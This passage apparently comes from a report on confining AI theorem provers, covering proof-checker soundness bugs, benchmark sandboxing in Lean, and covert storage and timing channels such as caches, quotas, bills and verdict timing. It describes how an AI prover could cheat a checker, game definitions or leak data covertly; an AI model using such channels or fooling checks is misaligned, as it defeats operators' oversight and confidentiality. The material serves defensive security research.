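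Paulson prefers an alternative that originated with Robin Milner, in which the programming language ensures that theorems can be created only through a small set of functions, one for each rule of logic, so the system need not store the proof. Paulson also criticizes systems like Lean for building complicated features, including the data types behind the Collatz bug, into the kernel. Isabelle derives such features from simpler principles outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot cause a contradiction. Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone who cares most about soundness, or ideally Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

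De Moura drew the opposite lesson from the same disproof. Fooling both checkers took a different bug in each, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. The later bug hunt supports de Moura's side better than the Collatz case did. Nanoda caught every mistake from the first round, as well as two attacks that an OpenAI agent built on one of the September bugs. Researchers were deliberately looking for these errors, but they are still cases of what Paulson had never seen. However, nanoda accepted a false proof based on another September bug, so a second checker is no guarantee.

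A second checker adds more protection the more it differs from the first. If each of two kernels independently had a 1% chance of accepting a bad proof, both would accept it one time in 10,000. But programmers can make the same mistakes, and a prover trying to get a bad proof accepted does not pick one at random. Lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because its author had copied that part of the official kernel's design. According to Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024), soundness bugs tend to occur where the developer never considered that something could go wrong, and a second developer might well overlook the same thing.

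Stored proofs have an advantage for confinement that Paulson does not discuss. Operators can export a proof term and check it on a clean machine, whereas in Milner's basic design they would have to rerun the prover's code to recheck its work. De Moura makes a similar point in rejecting a proposal to restrict the programming features that the Collatz disproof used. An attacker could bypass those features by writing a compiled file directly, so the kernel has to reject bad input by itself, in its own process.

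Max and Thomas, who wrote the LessWrong post, have bet $256 on whether these defenses will hold. Max bets that within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof will pass Comparator and get the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, who will take 48 hours or more to discover that it is flawed. He expects training on formal proofs to reward cheating. Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts will notice quickly because they can safely reload the exported file and examine it in many ways. Reviewers easily spotted the cheat in the Collatz disproof, although Kumar wasn't trying very hard to hide it. Experts couldn't examine a proof if the operators destroyed it after checking it.

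### Statements that mean something else

Even a perfect kernel would accept a true theorem that people had misread. This problem is growing because AI systems now write many of the formal statements as well as the proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena explains which tests AI-generated code needs before "checked in Lean" means much, and noted in November that nobody had yet run those tests systematically on these papers.

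Even when the statement is right, the formal proof may not match the written one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish finding any Lean proof of a fixed formal statement from faithfully translating a whole mathematical text. They prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem. They also show that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, does not match the written proof. The mismatch does not make the formal theorem false, since the kernel checked the formal proof.

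Such a mismatch is harmless if the operators fixed the formal statement in advance and only want a verdict. It matters if they also release a written explanation, because the prover can put any text there and the kernel does not check it.

The safest course is for people to write the challenge themselves. Böving called it "an easy trap" to have an AI generate the challenge from an untrusted source. Rute replied that many challenges would contain mistakes anyway, and that people often want to judge a proof for which nobody wrote a challenge.

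Comparator also allows challenges that leave a definition for the solver to fill in. According to its documentation, solvers can game many of these. For example, someone might ask for a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to some statement X, hoping that the solver will set X to "true" or "false". The solver can instead set X to the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. The documentation therefore calls for an additional verifier, possibly a person. Letting the solver fill in definitions can also let more information out. In another example, the solver must supply a number greater than 37. If the operators publish the answer, the solver can encode a message of any length in a sufficiently large number.

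### A working arrangement

Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, describes a setup that puts many of these precautions into practice. The benchmark contains 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, which a Gemini-based agent had translated into Lean for an earlier project. A model tries to prove or disprove each conjecture with a budget of $50. Every attempt uses three containers, which are isolated software environments, and none of them has network access:

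1. In the agent container, the model works on the proof, with Lean and other mathematical software. Only its Lean source code leaves.
2. The compile container has a clean copy of Lean and compiles the source. Any hostile code in the submission runs here, away from the verdict.
3. The scorer container receives the compiled file and compares it with a trusted copy of the statement.

The scorer uses SafeVerify, an older tool than Comparator that does a similar job. According to its documentation, Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, it replays the submission through the kernel, requires the statement and the definitions to match, and permits only Lean's three standard axioms. By default it does not recheck imported libraries, so the clean copy of Lean is important. It also loads the compiled file directly, which Comparator avoids because an attacker could tamper with that file. A successful attack of this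 kind would happen inside the scorer container and could falsify the verdict.

SafeVerify accepted Claude Opus 4.8's solutions to 147 of the conjectures. As a cross-check, Adamczewski ran Comparator on all of the model's submissions. Comparator rejected solutions to five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect and accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of resources, which lowered the total to 144. None of the differences came from an attack on the checker, and future versions of the benchmark will use Comparator.

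Adamczewski says the operators must still trust Lean's kernel, SafeVerify and the isolation between containers. A separate risk is that the formal statements may be mistranslations of the conjectures. The earlier project had people review the 44 conjectures it solved, and they found no mistranslations. But Adamczewski thinks that some of the 492 statements are probably wrong, and that wrong ones are likely to be easier to solve.

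The arrangement is designed for fair scoring and does not confine the model in Lampson's sense. Claude Opus 4.8 runs on a company's servers, so the conjecture and the model's work leave the operator's machine even though the containers have no network access. An operator who wanted confinement could keep the three containers and run a downloadable model locally. But containers on the same computer share its processors, memory and disk, so Lampson's covert channels would remain.

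## Storage and resource channels around the prover

Two containers can keep their files completely separate and still draw on the same disk space. If a program in one container can change how much space is free, and a program in the other can find out, information can pass between them. Kemmerer (1983), in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, set out the minimum conditions for a storage channel of this kind:

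1. The sender and the receiver both have access to the same attribute of a shared resource.
2. The sender can make that attribute change.
3. The receiver can detect the change.
4. The two have some way to start communicating and to keep events in the right order.

An attribute is a single property of a resource, such as whether a file is locked or how large it is. Distinguishing attributes from resources matters because a program that is not allowed to read a file might still learn its size. Kemmerer ignored channels between programs that are already allowed to communicate. A prover and the copy of Lean inside its sandbox can therefore share any information, provided the same restrictions apply to both.

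An analyst can usually tell from a description of the system who can change an attribute and who can observe it. Kemmerer admits that working out whether the two parties could coordinate takes imagination. To be safe, operators can assume that coordination is possible.

### The shared resource matrix

Kemmerer's method is a systematic search for these attributes. The published example is a small system in which programs open files to read them and lock files to write to them. A file cannot be open and locked at the same time. Each file has an "in-use set" listing the programs that have it open, and access rules determine which programs may read or write it.

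The analyst draws a table with a row for each attribute and a column for each operation. An R means that the operation refers to the attribute, and an M means that it can modify it. Three of the rows have these entries:

| Attribute | Operations marked R | Operations marked M |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Read | Write |
| Locked or not | Write, lock, unlock, open, ask if locked | Lock, unlock |
| In-use set | Read, lock, open, close, ask if open | Open, close |

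Next, the analyst adds indirect references. Suppose a login operation reads the password file and updates a list of active users. Any operation that reads the list might reveal something about the passwords, so the analyst also gives that operation an R in the row for the password file. The analyst repeats this step until no new entries appear, and a computer can do this work.

Only rows with both an R and an M can contain a storage channel. A file's security classes never change in this system, so the analyst excludes that row and checks each entry in the remaining five. An entry is harmless if the two programs could communicate legally anyway, if the receiver would learn nothing useful, or if the sender and the receiver are the same program.

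In the example, the two attributes that remain as potential channels are whether a file is locked and its in-use set. Opening a file to read it changes the in-use set, and a program that may only write to the file can find out whether the set is empty. This channel passes information from the reader to the writer, the reverse of the flow the access rules allow.

The result depends on how detailed the description is. The in-use set has no maximum size in the example, but a real one would, and exceeding it would cause an error that another program might notice. Kemmerer therefore recommended repeating the analysis on the formal specification and again on the finished code. Even the code can mislead, because an ordinary instruction may cause the operating system to move data between memory and disk and update a table that does not appear in the code.

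When Kemmerer and colleagues applied the matrix to a secure network front end, they found channels that could carry up to 5,000 bits per second, though 20 was typical. The designers then changed the system to block or slow these channels. Kemmerer did not claim that the method finds every channel. The method assumes that only one program is active at a time, but dozens of agents worked simultaneously on the Fermat formalization.

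### From attributes to source code

The matrix identifies suspicious attributes, but the analyst must still work out how anyone could use them. *Covert flow trees* (Kemmerer and Porras, 1991) made this step more systematic. A covert flow tree traces how information could pass from one attribute to another until a listening program detects it. Following its branches produces a comprehensive list of the operation sequences that would allow this. The technique is for storage channels, and neither it nor the matrix can find a channel through an attribute that the description leaves out.

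Descriptions of a system can omit many of the operations relevant to covert channels. Gligor's guide to covert channel analysis compares a matrix built from the Xenix reference manuals with an automated analysis of the Secure Xenix source code. Of the three file-system variables compared, the manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations on one and a third of those on another.

Information-flow analysis starts from the statements of a specification or program. If a program copies b into a, information flows from b to a. If it uses v to decide what to store in w, information flows from v to w, even though the program never copies v. A tool collects these flows and tries to prove that none runs from more secret to less secret data.

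According to Gligor, this approach misses no flow that leads to a covert channel in the text it analyzes, but it raises many false alarms. In Honeywell's secure system SCOMP, analysts could not prove 68 flows safe, but only 14 of those caused covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a program of about twenty lines, and all but one were false alarms.

Tsai, Gligor and Chandersekaran (1990), in *On the identification of covert storage channels in secure systems*, applied flow analysis to the source code of the Secure Xenix kernel. They identified the variables that programs could see or alter, worked out which operations shared them, and only then applied the security rules. This avoids many false alarms, but the work took two programmer-years. In principle, such an analysis can find every storage channel except those in the hardware.

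Some identified channels will never work in practice. Shieh explains that a flow usually depends on some condition, which may never hold while the system is running. An analyst still has to look for a realistic case in which the condition holds before dismissing the channel.

These are still the standard methods. Slides for a UC Davis (2026) computer security course list noninterference, the matrix, information-flow analysis and covert flow trees as ways to detect covert channels. A proving service would have far more code to analyze than Secure Xenix, including a modern operating system, container software and Lean. Its operators would probably find it easier to reduce what the containers share than to analyze all that code.

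### Lemma libraries and caches

A growing lemma library is an obvious storage channel between questions, and Lampson's no-memory condition rules out sharing one between customers. A copy of Mathlib that the prover can read but not modify is much safer, because the prover can't store anything in it. The same is true of the offline snapshot of 476,000 mathematics papers that Adamczewski gave to some models in OEIS Open.

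Reading can still leave traces, as it does with the in-use set. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) discusses a program that locks shared data while reading it, which another program can detect when it tries to write. One remedy is to read without a lock, check whether the data changed in the meantime, and start again if it did, but a program reading a long file that changes often might then never finish.

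For a prover, a private copy of Mathlib is simpler and needs only extra disk space. Proctor and Neumann also suggest copying new versions of a file from less secret machines to more secret ones. Operators could update the prover's copy of Mathlib this way without sending anything back. The copy would sometimes be out of date, but this matters little for most problems.

Caches need the same treatment. In AlphaProof Nexus, the earlier system that Adamczewski compares with the newer models, many agents share a cache of verdicts on intermediate goals. Such a cache is harmless if the operators use it for a single question and then delete it. If it persisted from one customer to the next, it would amount to a lemma library, and the mere existence of an entry could reveal what another customer had been working on.

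Deleting caches means repeating work, but the loss may be modest. The simple agents in OEIS Open had no shared cache, and the best of them resolved over three times as many conjectures as AlphaProof Nexus at a similar cost. They also used newer models, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cache. Adamczewski also tried a more elaborate agent with persistent memory and helpers, which did no better than the simple one. None of these experiments measured the benefit of reusing lemmas across problems, where a permanent library would presumably help most.

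### Logs and error messages

Operators keep logs partly to detect misuse, but the prover can change a log and a person can read it. Analysts can easily overlook logging code. According to Gligor, much of SCOMP's code, including code for auditing, debugging and monitoring performance, had no counterpart in the formal specification. Analysts had considered this code irrelevant to security, even though its variables could provide storage channels.

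Logs also catch fewer leaks than one might hope. Shieh and Gligor (1990), in *Auditing the use of covert storage channels in secure systems*, argued that logging systems that barely met the US government's criteria would miss many uses of storage channels. Fixing this would require major changes to the systems' design.

A simple defence is to restrict the logs to people who are allowed to see the confidential problem. Proctor and Neumann use the same reasoning to tolerate covert channels between users with identical clearances, since those users gain nothing by exploiting them. Restricting the logs makes faults harder to fix, because outside engineers cannot read them, and it does not protect permitted readers from a persuasive message in the logs.

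Error messages can leak information even when the system refuses a request. Millen (1987) cites access-denial messages as an example of how information can escape from a system whose access rules seem airtight. A refusal may reveal that a file exists, that somebody is using it, or that the disk is full.

Proctor and Neumann describe a trade-off that arises when a user sends data to a more secret part of a system. Reporting whether there was room for the data reveals something about activity on the secret side, but without a report the user never knows whether the data arrived. The system could reserve enough space for every possible request, but that might waste much of it.

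The operators of a prover can report every failure, including a timeout or a full disk, as "no accepted proof". The customer then cannot tell whether to fix the proof, buy more memory or give up.

### Quotas and the verdict

A verdict can depend on resources as well as on the proof, as Adamczewski found with two of the proofs in OEIS Open. Rejections that depend on resources could be much more common for proofs with millions of lines.

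A failure of this kind does not let the prover send more information through its own verdict, since it could have withheld the proof anyway. The problem is more serious when the checker shares memory with other jobs, because the verdict on one customer's problem could then depend on how much memory another customer's prover was using. The verdict would still be limited to one bit, but that bit might carry information about the other customer's work.

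Secure Xenix had many resources that programs could exhaust, including disk space and the tables of open files and running programs. Proctor and Neumann argue that sharing such resources according to current demand inherently creates covert channels. They consider three alternatives:

- Static allocation gives each party a fixed share that nobody else can borrow. It is the simplest approach and usually the most wasteful.
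- Delayed allocation lets a more secret job borrow unused capacity from a less secret one, which can reclaim it at any time. To hide whether the capacity was free or on loan, the system must hand it over equally slowly in both cases.
- Manual allocation lets operators change the shares, but only on the basis of information that untrusted programs cannot influence, such as how many people have logged in.

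Delayed allocation is of little use between customers of a proving service, because it relies on one job being more secret than the other, so that information may flow in one direction. If two customers both have unpublished conjectures, information must not flow either way, and Proctor and Neumann say these customers cannot borrow resources from each other. Manual allocation is more promising, because the operators could divide the machine according to what each customer booked before the run.

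A quota must reserve resources as well as limit them. Suppose a machine has 512 gigabytes of memory and runs eight provers, each limited to 128. Their limits add up to twice the machine's memory, so one prover's use could still affect another's. Reserving 64 gigabytes for each prover would prevent this, but a prover that needed 100 would then fail even if the other seven were idle.

Fixed quotas are not enough for counters, such as Secure Xenix's number of free disk blocks or the identification numbers it assigns to new programs, because a program can observe a count without exhausting a resource. The natural defence is to give each container its own counts and hide the machine-wide ones. Gligor also mentions randomizing identifiers to add noise, which slows a channel but does not close it.

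The checker should have its own reserved memory, and operators should fix its limits before they see the proof. A limit in seconds is less reliable than a limit on the number of steps, because a busy machine completes fewer steps per second. Operators could rerun every proof that fails at the limit with a higher limit, provided they decided on this in advance and still release a single verdict on each.

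### The bill for computing

Lampson's example of a bill that leaks information applies to provers that charge for usage. Adamczewski published costs, rounded to the nearest dollar, for many of the successful attempts in OEIS Open. With a budget of $50, a bill rounded this way has 51 possible values, so it can carry up to 5.7 bits. A bill rounded to the nearest cent could carry up to 12.3 bits.

A flat fee reduces this to zero. The conjectures that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved cost about $10 each on average. If each of the other 345 cost the full $50, the average for all 492 would be about $38. A service could break even by charging that for every conjecture, although it would lose money on harder ones.

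A flat fee does not hide the prover's activity from whoever supplies the computers. To hide it, the operators would have to use the full $50 of computing on every conjecture, even after finding a proof. On the same assumption, this would raise the total cost by just under a third, from about $18,700 to $24,600. The increase is fairly small because most attempts fail and use up their budget anyway. It would be much larger for a prover that solved nearly everything quickly.

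### A clean start and a separate machine

Even with private copies and quotas, each customer's data stays on a machine that somebody else will use later. Proctor and Neumann describe a terminal with a reset button that must erase every trace of earlier work, including the screen and all temporary memory, before the user can switch to a different level of secrecy. They warn against making the terminal too sophisticated, because a full workstation would be much harder to clear reliably.

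A prover is more like the workstation. Its operators can delete the containers after each question and start again from a trusted copy, which takes little time compared with a run of several hours. However, deleting a container may leave state behind in the operating system or the hardware beneath it.

Proctor and Neumann eventually concluded that a general-purpose processor shared between levels of secrecy would be either impractical or insecure. They saw little value in merely slowing the channels down. Even at a millionth of a bit per second, a channel can leak the answer to a yes-or-no question in under twelve days. They recommended a separate processor for each level, connected by specially designed disks and network equipment. They thought the disks were feasible, but nobody had tried to build one.

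The most extreme version has no electronic connections between machines, and people carry any data from one to another. Proctor and Neumann considered this too inconvenient for most organizations and warned that complicated manual procedures lead to accidental leaks. The arrangement suits a prover better than most software, because only a formal statement has to go in and only a verdict has to come out. Its main drawback is the amount of hardware it needs. A service with a thousand customers cannot easily give each one a permanent machine, though one customer's questions can share a machine if they concern the same secrets.

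Releasing an answer can be unsafe even when the machines are separate. Proctor and Neumann regard every transfer from a more secret level to a less secret one as a covert channel, because other data can accompany what people meant to release. They suggest that a person perform some critical step. This is easy for a bare verdict, but a person cannot inspect a long proof for hidden messages.

### The Guillotine design

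Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), in *Guillotine*, propose building the separation into the hardware. Guillotine is a design for a hypervisor, the software that controls what other systems on a computer can do. Ordinary hypervisors run on the same processor cores as the programs they supervise, so traces of both can mix inside the processor. Guillotine would divide the machine as follows:

- The model and the hypervisor run on different cores, with separate memory and caches. The model's cores have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory.
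- The hypervisor can pause the model, read and change its memory, clear the internal state of its cores, and cut their power.
- The model cannot contact disks, networks or graphics processors directly. It places a request in a small shared area of memory, and the hypervisor decides whether to carry it out.
- The hypervisor limits how often the model can interrupt it, so that a flood of requests cannot keep it from its other work.

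Clearing the cores addresses an unusual leak, in which a model hides information in the processor to find later. Mickens and colleagues point out that the model would be both sender and receiver. Operators would also need this protection if they wanted a prover to forget one question before starting the next.

The separation is mainly meant to stop a model from learning how its sandbox works and then escaping. It would also help prevent leaks to other programs, because Guillotine assigns cores and memory to a model instead of sharing them according to demand. Like other forms of static allocation, this risks leaving hardware idle.

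The design is less complete for graphics processors, which do most of the computation for a large model. They hold caches of earlier text and intermediate results, and Mickens and colleagues do not explain how to clear these between customers. Both sides can also still read and change the shared area of memory. That area would need its own analysis, though a much smaller one than a whole operating system would.

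Mickens and colleagues report no prototype or measurements, so the paper gives no figures for how much Guillotine would slow a model down or how much information would still leak. They acknowledge Guillotine would make models more expensive to run, and suggest that governments require it for dangerous models or reduce the legal liability of companies that use it. They also want a formal proof that the hypervisor's software is correct, which they expect to take a great deal of work.

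A prover's operators could get part of this separation with ordinary equipment by running the prover on one computer and the final checker on another. Only the statement and the Lean source file would need to pass between them, and the checker's computer could have fixed resources and be reset before each proof. The operators would not have Guillotine's private connection to the model's memory, so any software monitoring the prover would still share its machine.

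## Timing channels and how they have been narrowed

Even if the checker has its own computer, fixed resources and a clean start, an observer can still record when it returns its verdict. A channel that depends on this kind of observation is a timing channel. According to Gligor, the sender and receiver in a timing channel rely on a common time reference, such as a clock, while those in a storage channel need only stored values.

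### Storage, timing or both

Storage and timing channels overlap in practice. Gligor sees no fundamental difference between them in theory, and keeps the distinction only because the US government's criteria use it. A timing channel becomes a storage channel if the two parties coordinate through stored values instead of a clock, and a storage channel becomes a timing channel if they do the reverse.

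Wray (1992), an engineer at Digital Equipment Corporation, argued that some channels have aspects of both storage and timing channels. The University of Texas lecture *Covert Channels II* gives an example with a shared disk that first serves the request nearest its read head. If one program requests data on both sides of the head, the order of the two answers depends on where another program last read. The head's position is stored state, like a lock on a file, but the receiver learns it from the order of the answers, without using a clock. The lecture asks students whether this is a storage channel, a timing channel, neither or both.

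Wray described a timing channel as a comparison between two clocks. One is a steady reference, and the sender can speed up or slow down the other. Almost anything that happens repeatedly can serve as a clock, including a program's count of its own steps. In the disk example, each answer can act as the clock for the other. Wray also gave a method for constructing every channel with timing characteristics in a system, and argued that this method and Kemmerer's matrix could together find all of the system's channels. This presumably holds only if the analyst has listed every clock, just as the matrix needs a complete list of attributes.

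Operators can defend against the channel through either clock, by stopping the sender from changing the second clock or by denying the receiver an accurate reference clock. Denying the reference works only against receivers inside the machine, because a receiver outside it can use a clock the operators don't control, such as a wristwatch.

### What the moment of a verdict can carry

If the checker announces acceptance as soon as it finishes, each moment that the receiver can distinguish is a separate possible outcome. With 1,023 such moments, plus the possibility of no announcement, there are 1,024 outcomes, so the prover can send up to 10 bits instead of 1.

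The prover cannot submit a proof before finding it, but this reduces the amount it can leak surprisingly little. If it finds the proof halfway through the run, it can still choose among 512 moments to submit it or submit nothing, which conveys just over 9 bits. With only a tenth of the run left, it can still send almost 7 bits.

A more precise clock increases the leak, but only slowly. The longest successful run of h1 lasted 95 hours, or 342,000 seconds, so a receiver who times the announcement to the second can get up to 18.4 bits. Timing it to the millisecond adds another 10 bits. Over the 672 problems in PutnamBench, timing to the second would raise the maximum leak from 84 bytes to about 1.5 kilobytes.

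Blurring the announcement time slightly still leaves room for many bits. If operators rounded every announcement up to the next full minute, there would still be 5,700 possible times in 95 hours, or 12.5 bits. To get close to one bit, they need to remove nearly all the possible times.

### Release at a fixed time

The simplest way to narrow the timing channel is to choose a single release time before the run starts. At that time, the operators announce "proof accepted" if the checker has accepted a proof, and "no accepted proof" otherwise. There are only two outcomes, so the verdict and its timing together carry at most one bit. This limit holds for any prover and any receiver, however precise the receiver's clock is.

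A prover can influence how long its proof takes to check, so the submission deadline must be well before the release time, and the checker must report "no accepted proof" if it has not finished by the release time. The program that makes the announcement should also run on a machine that the prover cannot slow down. Otherwise the prover might reopen the channel by using a heavy load to delay the announcement by a few milliseconds.

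Users have to wait for verdicts, but batching makes the wait much shorter than the seven years it would take to give each PutnamBench problem its own 95-hour slot. Within the sandbox, the prover can start each problem as soon as it finishes the last, because nobody outside can see when it does so, and the processors never need to sit idle. The operators then release all 672 verdicts together, in the order of the original list, so the total leak is still at most 672 bits. One problem's verdict may now depend on how long the prover spent on another, so every problem in a batch should come from the same customer.

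Operators who want some answers sooner can allow several release times. With releases at 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96 hours, there are six possible outcomes, including the case where no proof is accepted, so each problem leaks at most 2.6 bits. If a proof takes more than three hours to find, the delay before its release is never longer than the search. This seems worthwhile for a customer who can tolerate an extra bit or two of leakage.

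### Predictive mitigation

A fixed schedule is harder to choose for a service that answers requests continually. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) proposes wrapping such a service in a "mitigator" that delays its outputs. The mitigator treats the service as a black box, so it can be used without knowing why the service's timing varies. It can keep the leak below any chosen bound, but it reduces performance. The paper also shows that mitigators work against some known timing attacks.

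The mitigator predicts when outputs will be ready, and then makes them come out when predicted. A simple version, which doubles its delay after each mistake, shows why the leak can grow so slowly:

1. The mitigator schedules one output per tick. If an output is ready early, it waits for its slot.
2. If no output is ready for a slot, the prediction has failed, and the mitigator doubles the gap between all later slots.
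3. As long as the predictions hold, the receiver learns nothing from the timing, because anybody could have worked out the schedule in advance. Only the failures carry information.
4. Because the gap keeps doubling, k failures take at least 2ᵏ − 1 ticks. There can therefore be at most log₂(T + 1) failures in T ticks.
5. Each possible failure either happens at one of the T ticks or does not happen. This allows at most (T + 1) raised to the power log₂(T + 1) patterns, so the timing leaks at most (log₂(T + 1))² bits.

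Over 1,023 ticks the limit is 100 bits, while a service that could choose freely at every tick whether to produce an output could send 1,023. The difference grows with time. If a tick is one second, the limit is about 620 bits for the first year and another 51 for the second, while the unrestricted service could send over 31 million bits a year. These figures don't include information in the contents of the outputs.

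The main drawback is that one slow answer delays all later answers. If a difficult conjecture raises the gap to 64 hours, somebody with an easy lemma may wait days. A malicious prover could cause this on purpose, so operators can't guarantee decent service even though the leak is limited.

*Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, 2011) extended the method to services with many clients by letting the predictions depend on any public information. For a prover, this could include the computing budget a customer has bought. The operators could keep separate schedules for $5 and $50 problems, so that failures on the $50 problems need not slow down the $5 ones. They would then have to add each schedule's leak to the total.

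### Receivers on the same hardware

A program that shares hardware with the prover can receive information through a timing channel without waiting for the verdict. In *Timing Channels* (1990), the Multics engineer Van Vleck recalls telling his colleague Bob Mullen in about 1976 that such channels were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later, Mullen demonstrated two programs on a busy machine at MIT. A phrase typed into one came out of the other a few seconds later, at the speed of a teletype and with an occasional wrong letter.

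The two programs communicated through the time it took to read pages of a public library file, which was shorter if the pages were already in memory. Neither program broke the access rules. Mullen pointed out, as Lampson had, that noise would not stop such a channel. Van Vleck concluded that any dynamically shared resource is a channel. A copy of Mathlib shared between provers is the same kind of file, which is another reason to give each prover its own copy.

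Modern processors have many more shared parts. The most important are caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data. When one program's data displaces another's, the second program has to fetch its data again, and it can notice the delay. *Fantastic Timers and Where to Find Them* collects several measured rates. *Fantastic Timers and Where to Find Them* gives the following figures for programs that cooperate to communicate:

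| What the programs shared | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| Memory bus, which connects processors to memory | 746 bits per second |
| Memory chips, between virtual machines on different cores | 309,000 bits per second |
| Processor cache, between two machines in Amazon's cloud | over 360,000 bits per second |

At the last rate, a prover could send the compressed proof of the Riemann hypothesis in two days. These measurements come from ordinary processors. Several jobs may also share caches and memory on graphics processors, so operators have no reason to assume graphics processors are safer.

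Some of these channels arise from the hardware. Gligor calls them fundamental because they exist under any operating system specification as long as programs share processors, buses or memory. Giving each processor its own cache reduces competition for the bus but does not close the channel, since programs can use more data than their caches hold.

Networks also have covert channels, because encryption hides a message's contents but not its timing or size. Venkatraman and Newman-Wolfe, in *Capacity Estimation and Auditability of Network Covert Channels*, estimate that some simple network channels could be several orders of magnitude faster than those inside a single computer. Their strictest defence is a fixed schedule on which every machine sends every other machine the same number of equal-sized packets, with dummy packets to fill the gaps. This hides the real traffic but cannot adapt when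 the load changes. A more flexible schedule can adapt, but it reopens a small, noisy channel. The choice of schedule matters for a large model that runs on many connected computers if outsiders can observe the network between them.

### Fuzzy time

In the early 1990s Digital Equipment Corporation tried to deal with fast hardware channels in its VAX security kernel, which let several virtual machines share one computer and was designed to meet the highest US security rating. Hu had found that programs on different processors could communicate through the memory bus at more than 1,000 bits per second. Hu's solution was "fuzzy time", a set of techniques that add noise to every clock available to a program.

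Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* describes a kernel that held back every event a program could use as a clock, such as a timer signal or the completion of a disk read. The kernel delivered these events at the next tick of a fuzzy clock, which ticked at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds. It also rounded the time of day to the nearest tenth of a second. This limited a receiver to about 50 readings per second. Each processor had its own fuzzy clock, so the sender did not know when the receiver was taking readings.

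In the company's tests, the bus channel fell to less than 10 bits per second, and fuzzy time used only 5–6% of the processor's capacity. But Gray points out that the tests showed only how fast the company's own analysts had managed to communicate. Better programs might communicate faster, so the result is a lower bound on the channel's capacity, and a security engineer needs an upper bound. Hu believed that calculating the capacity was intractable, and Gray tried and failed. Trostle (1993) later analysed a model of a fuzzy-time system and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second, well above the rate in the company's bus tests. Trostle suggested changes to the scheduler that would close the channel or reduce its capacity.

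A covert channel running at 10 bits per second can still leak over 400 kilobytes in 95 hours, so fuzzy time is a weak defence during long proof searches.

It also could not be used by programs that need accurate time, and nobody had measured how much longer users waited for a response. It needed so many random numbers that the designers settled for a lower-quality generator, and an attacker who could predict the ticks would undo much of the protection. Gray proposed instead that the bus switch at random between an ordinary mode and a secure mode that closes the channel. This allows accurate clocks and lets operators calculate the trade-off between leakage and speed. Operators who want no leak through the bus can keep it in secure mode all the time.

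The US Naval Research Laboratory's Pump, as Venkatraman and Newman-Wolfe describe it, is a buffer between a less secret system and a more secret one. It also relies on noise, but in its acknowledgements of incoming messages, which it sends at partly random times. The sender can confirm that its data arrived without learning much from the timing about activity on the secret side. This eases the trade-off that Proctor and Neumann described between reliable delivery and secrecy, though random delays alone would not hide whether there was room for the data. A prover that receives one statement at the start of each run hardly needs a Pump, but a service with a constant stream of incoming problems might.

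Fuzzy time returned with cloud computing and web browsers, which run strangers' programs on shared hardware. *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen* (Vattikonda, Das and Shacham, 2011) considered it for virtual machines in the cloud, where programs can read a very precise count of elapsed processor cycles. Browser makers tried coarser clocks. *Trusted Browsers for Uncertain Times* (Kohlbrenner and Shacham, 2016) showed that web pages could make such clocks about a hundred times more precise, and found several new ways to tell the time without an official clock. One would expect this from Wray's account, because coarsening one clock leaves all the others usable.

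*Deterministic Browser* (2017) argued that random jitter only makes timing attacks take longer. It proposed a stricter approach, a browser that provably prevents these attacks by making the timing a page can observe deterministic. This resembles the virtual time that Lipner considered in 1975. Crowell, Ng and colleagues (2013) explain in *The Confinement Problem* that virtual time is hard to provide on an ordinary computer because a function would always have to appear to take the same time, whatever other programs were doing.

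A prover can do mathematics without knowing the time, so its operators can remove its clocks and budget its work in steps instead of seconds. This would make it harder for the prover to learn about its surroundings by timing them. It would do much less to stop the prover from sending information through the timing of its actions, because a program can pace itself by counting its own steps. An observer outside the machine could still time those actions with a separate clock.

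### Time protection

Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2019), in *Time Protection*, went back to the shared hardware itself. Operating systems already stop programs from reading each other's memory. Ge and colleagues argue that they should also stop one program's activity from affecting another's speed. They built this into seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs that it keeps data confidential, except through timing. Their method combines several measures:

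- When a processor core switches from one program to another, the kernel clears the core's small caches and other traces of the first program.
- Clearing the large caches would take too long, so the kernel divides them by controlling which parts of memory each program receives. Each program also gets its own copy of almost the entire kernel.
- Clearing a cache takes longer if the last program changed more of its contents. The kernel therefore always waits for the longest time that clearing could take.
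- Only devices that belong to the current program may interrupt it.

To test the system, Ge and colleagues sent random symbols through each channel and estimated the mutual information between what went in and what the receiver measured. They compared this with the apparent information in randomly shuffled data, where any correlation is an accident. The results include the following:

| Channel | Bits per use, unprotected | With time protection |
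|---|---|---|
| Small data cache (Intel) | 4.0 | No leak detected |
| Second-level cache (Intel) | 2.7 | 0.05 |
| Time taken to clear the cache (Arm) | 1.4 | No leak detected |
| Timer interrupts (Intel) | 0.9 | No leak detected |
| Shared kernel (Intel) | 0.79 | Below the test's resolution |

The unprotected shared-kernel channel could carry 395 bits per second. The data on how long the Arm processor took to clear its cache were so noisy that the test could have missed a leak of about 0.2 bits. Ge and colleagues say that samples can never prove the absence of a leak.

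The remaining leak in the second-level cache, 0.05 bits per use, came mostly from the prefetcher, which guesses what data a program will need next and which the kernel could not reset. Disabling the prefetcher reduced the leak to 0.006 bits per use. With it enabled, if programs could use this channel as often as the shared-kernel one, the channel would carry about 25 bits per second, or roughly a megabyte in 95 hours. Clearing all the caches at every switch also closed the channel, but with a switch every 10 milliseconds this took about 3% of the processor's time, compared with 0.3% for time protection.

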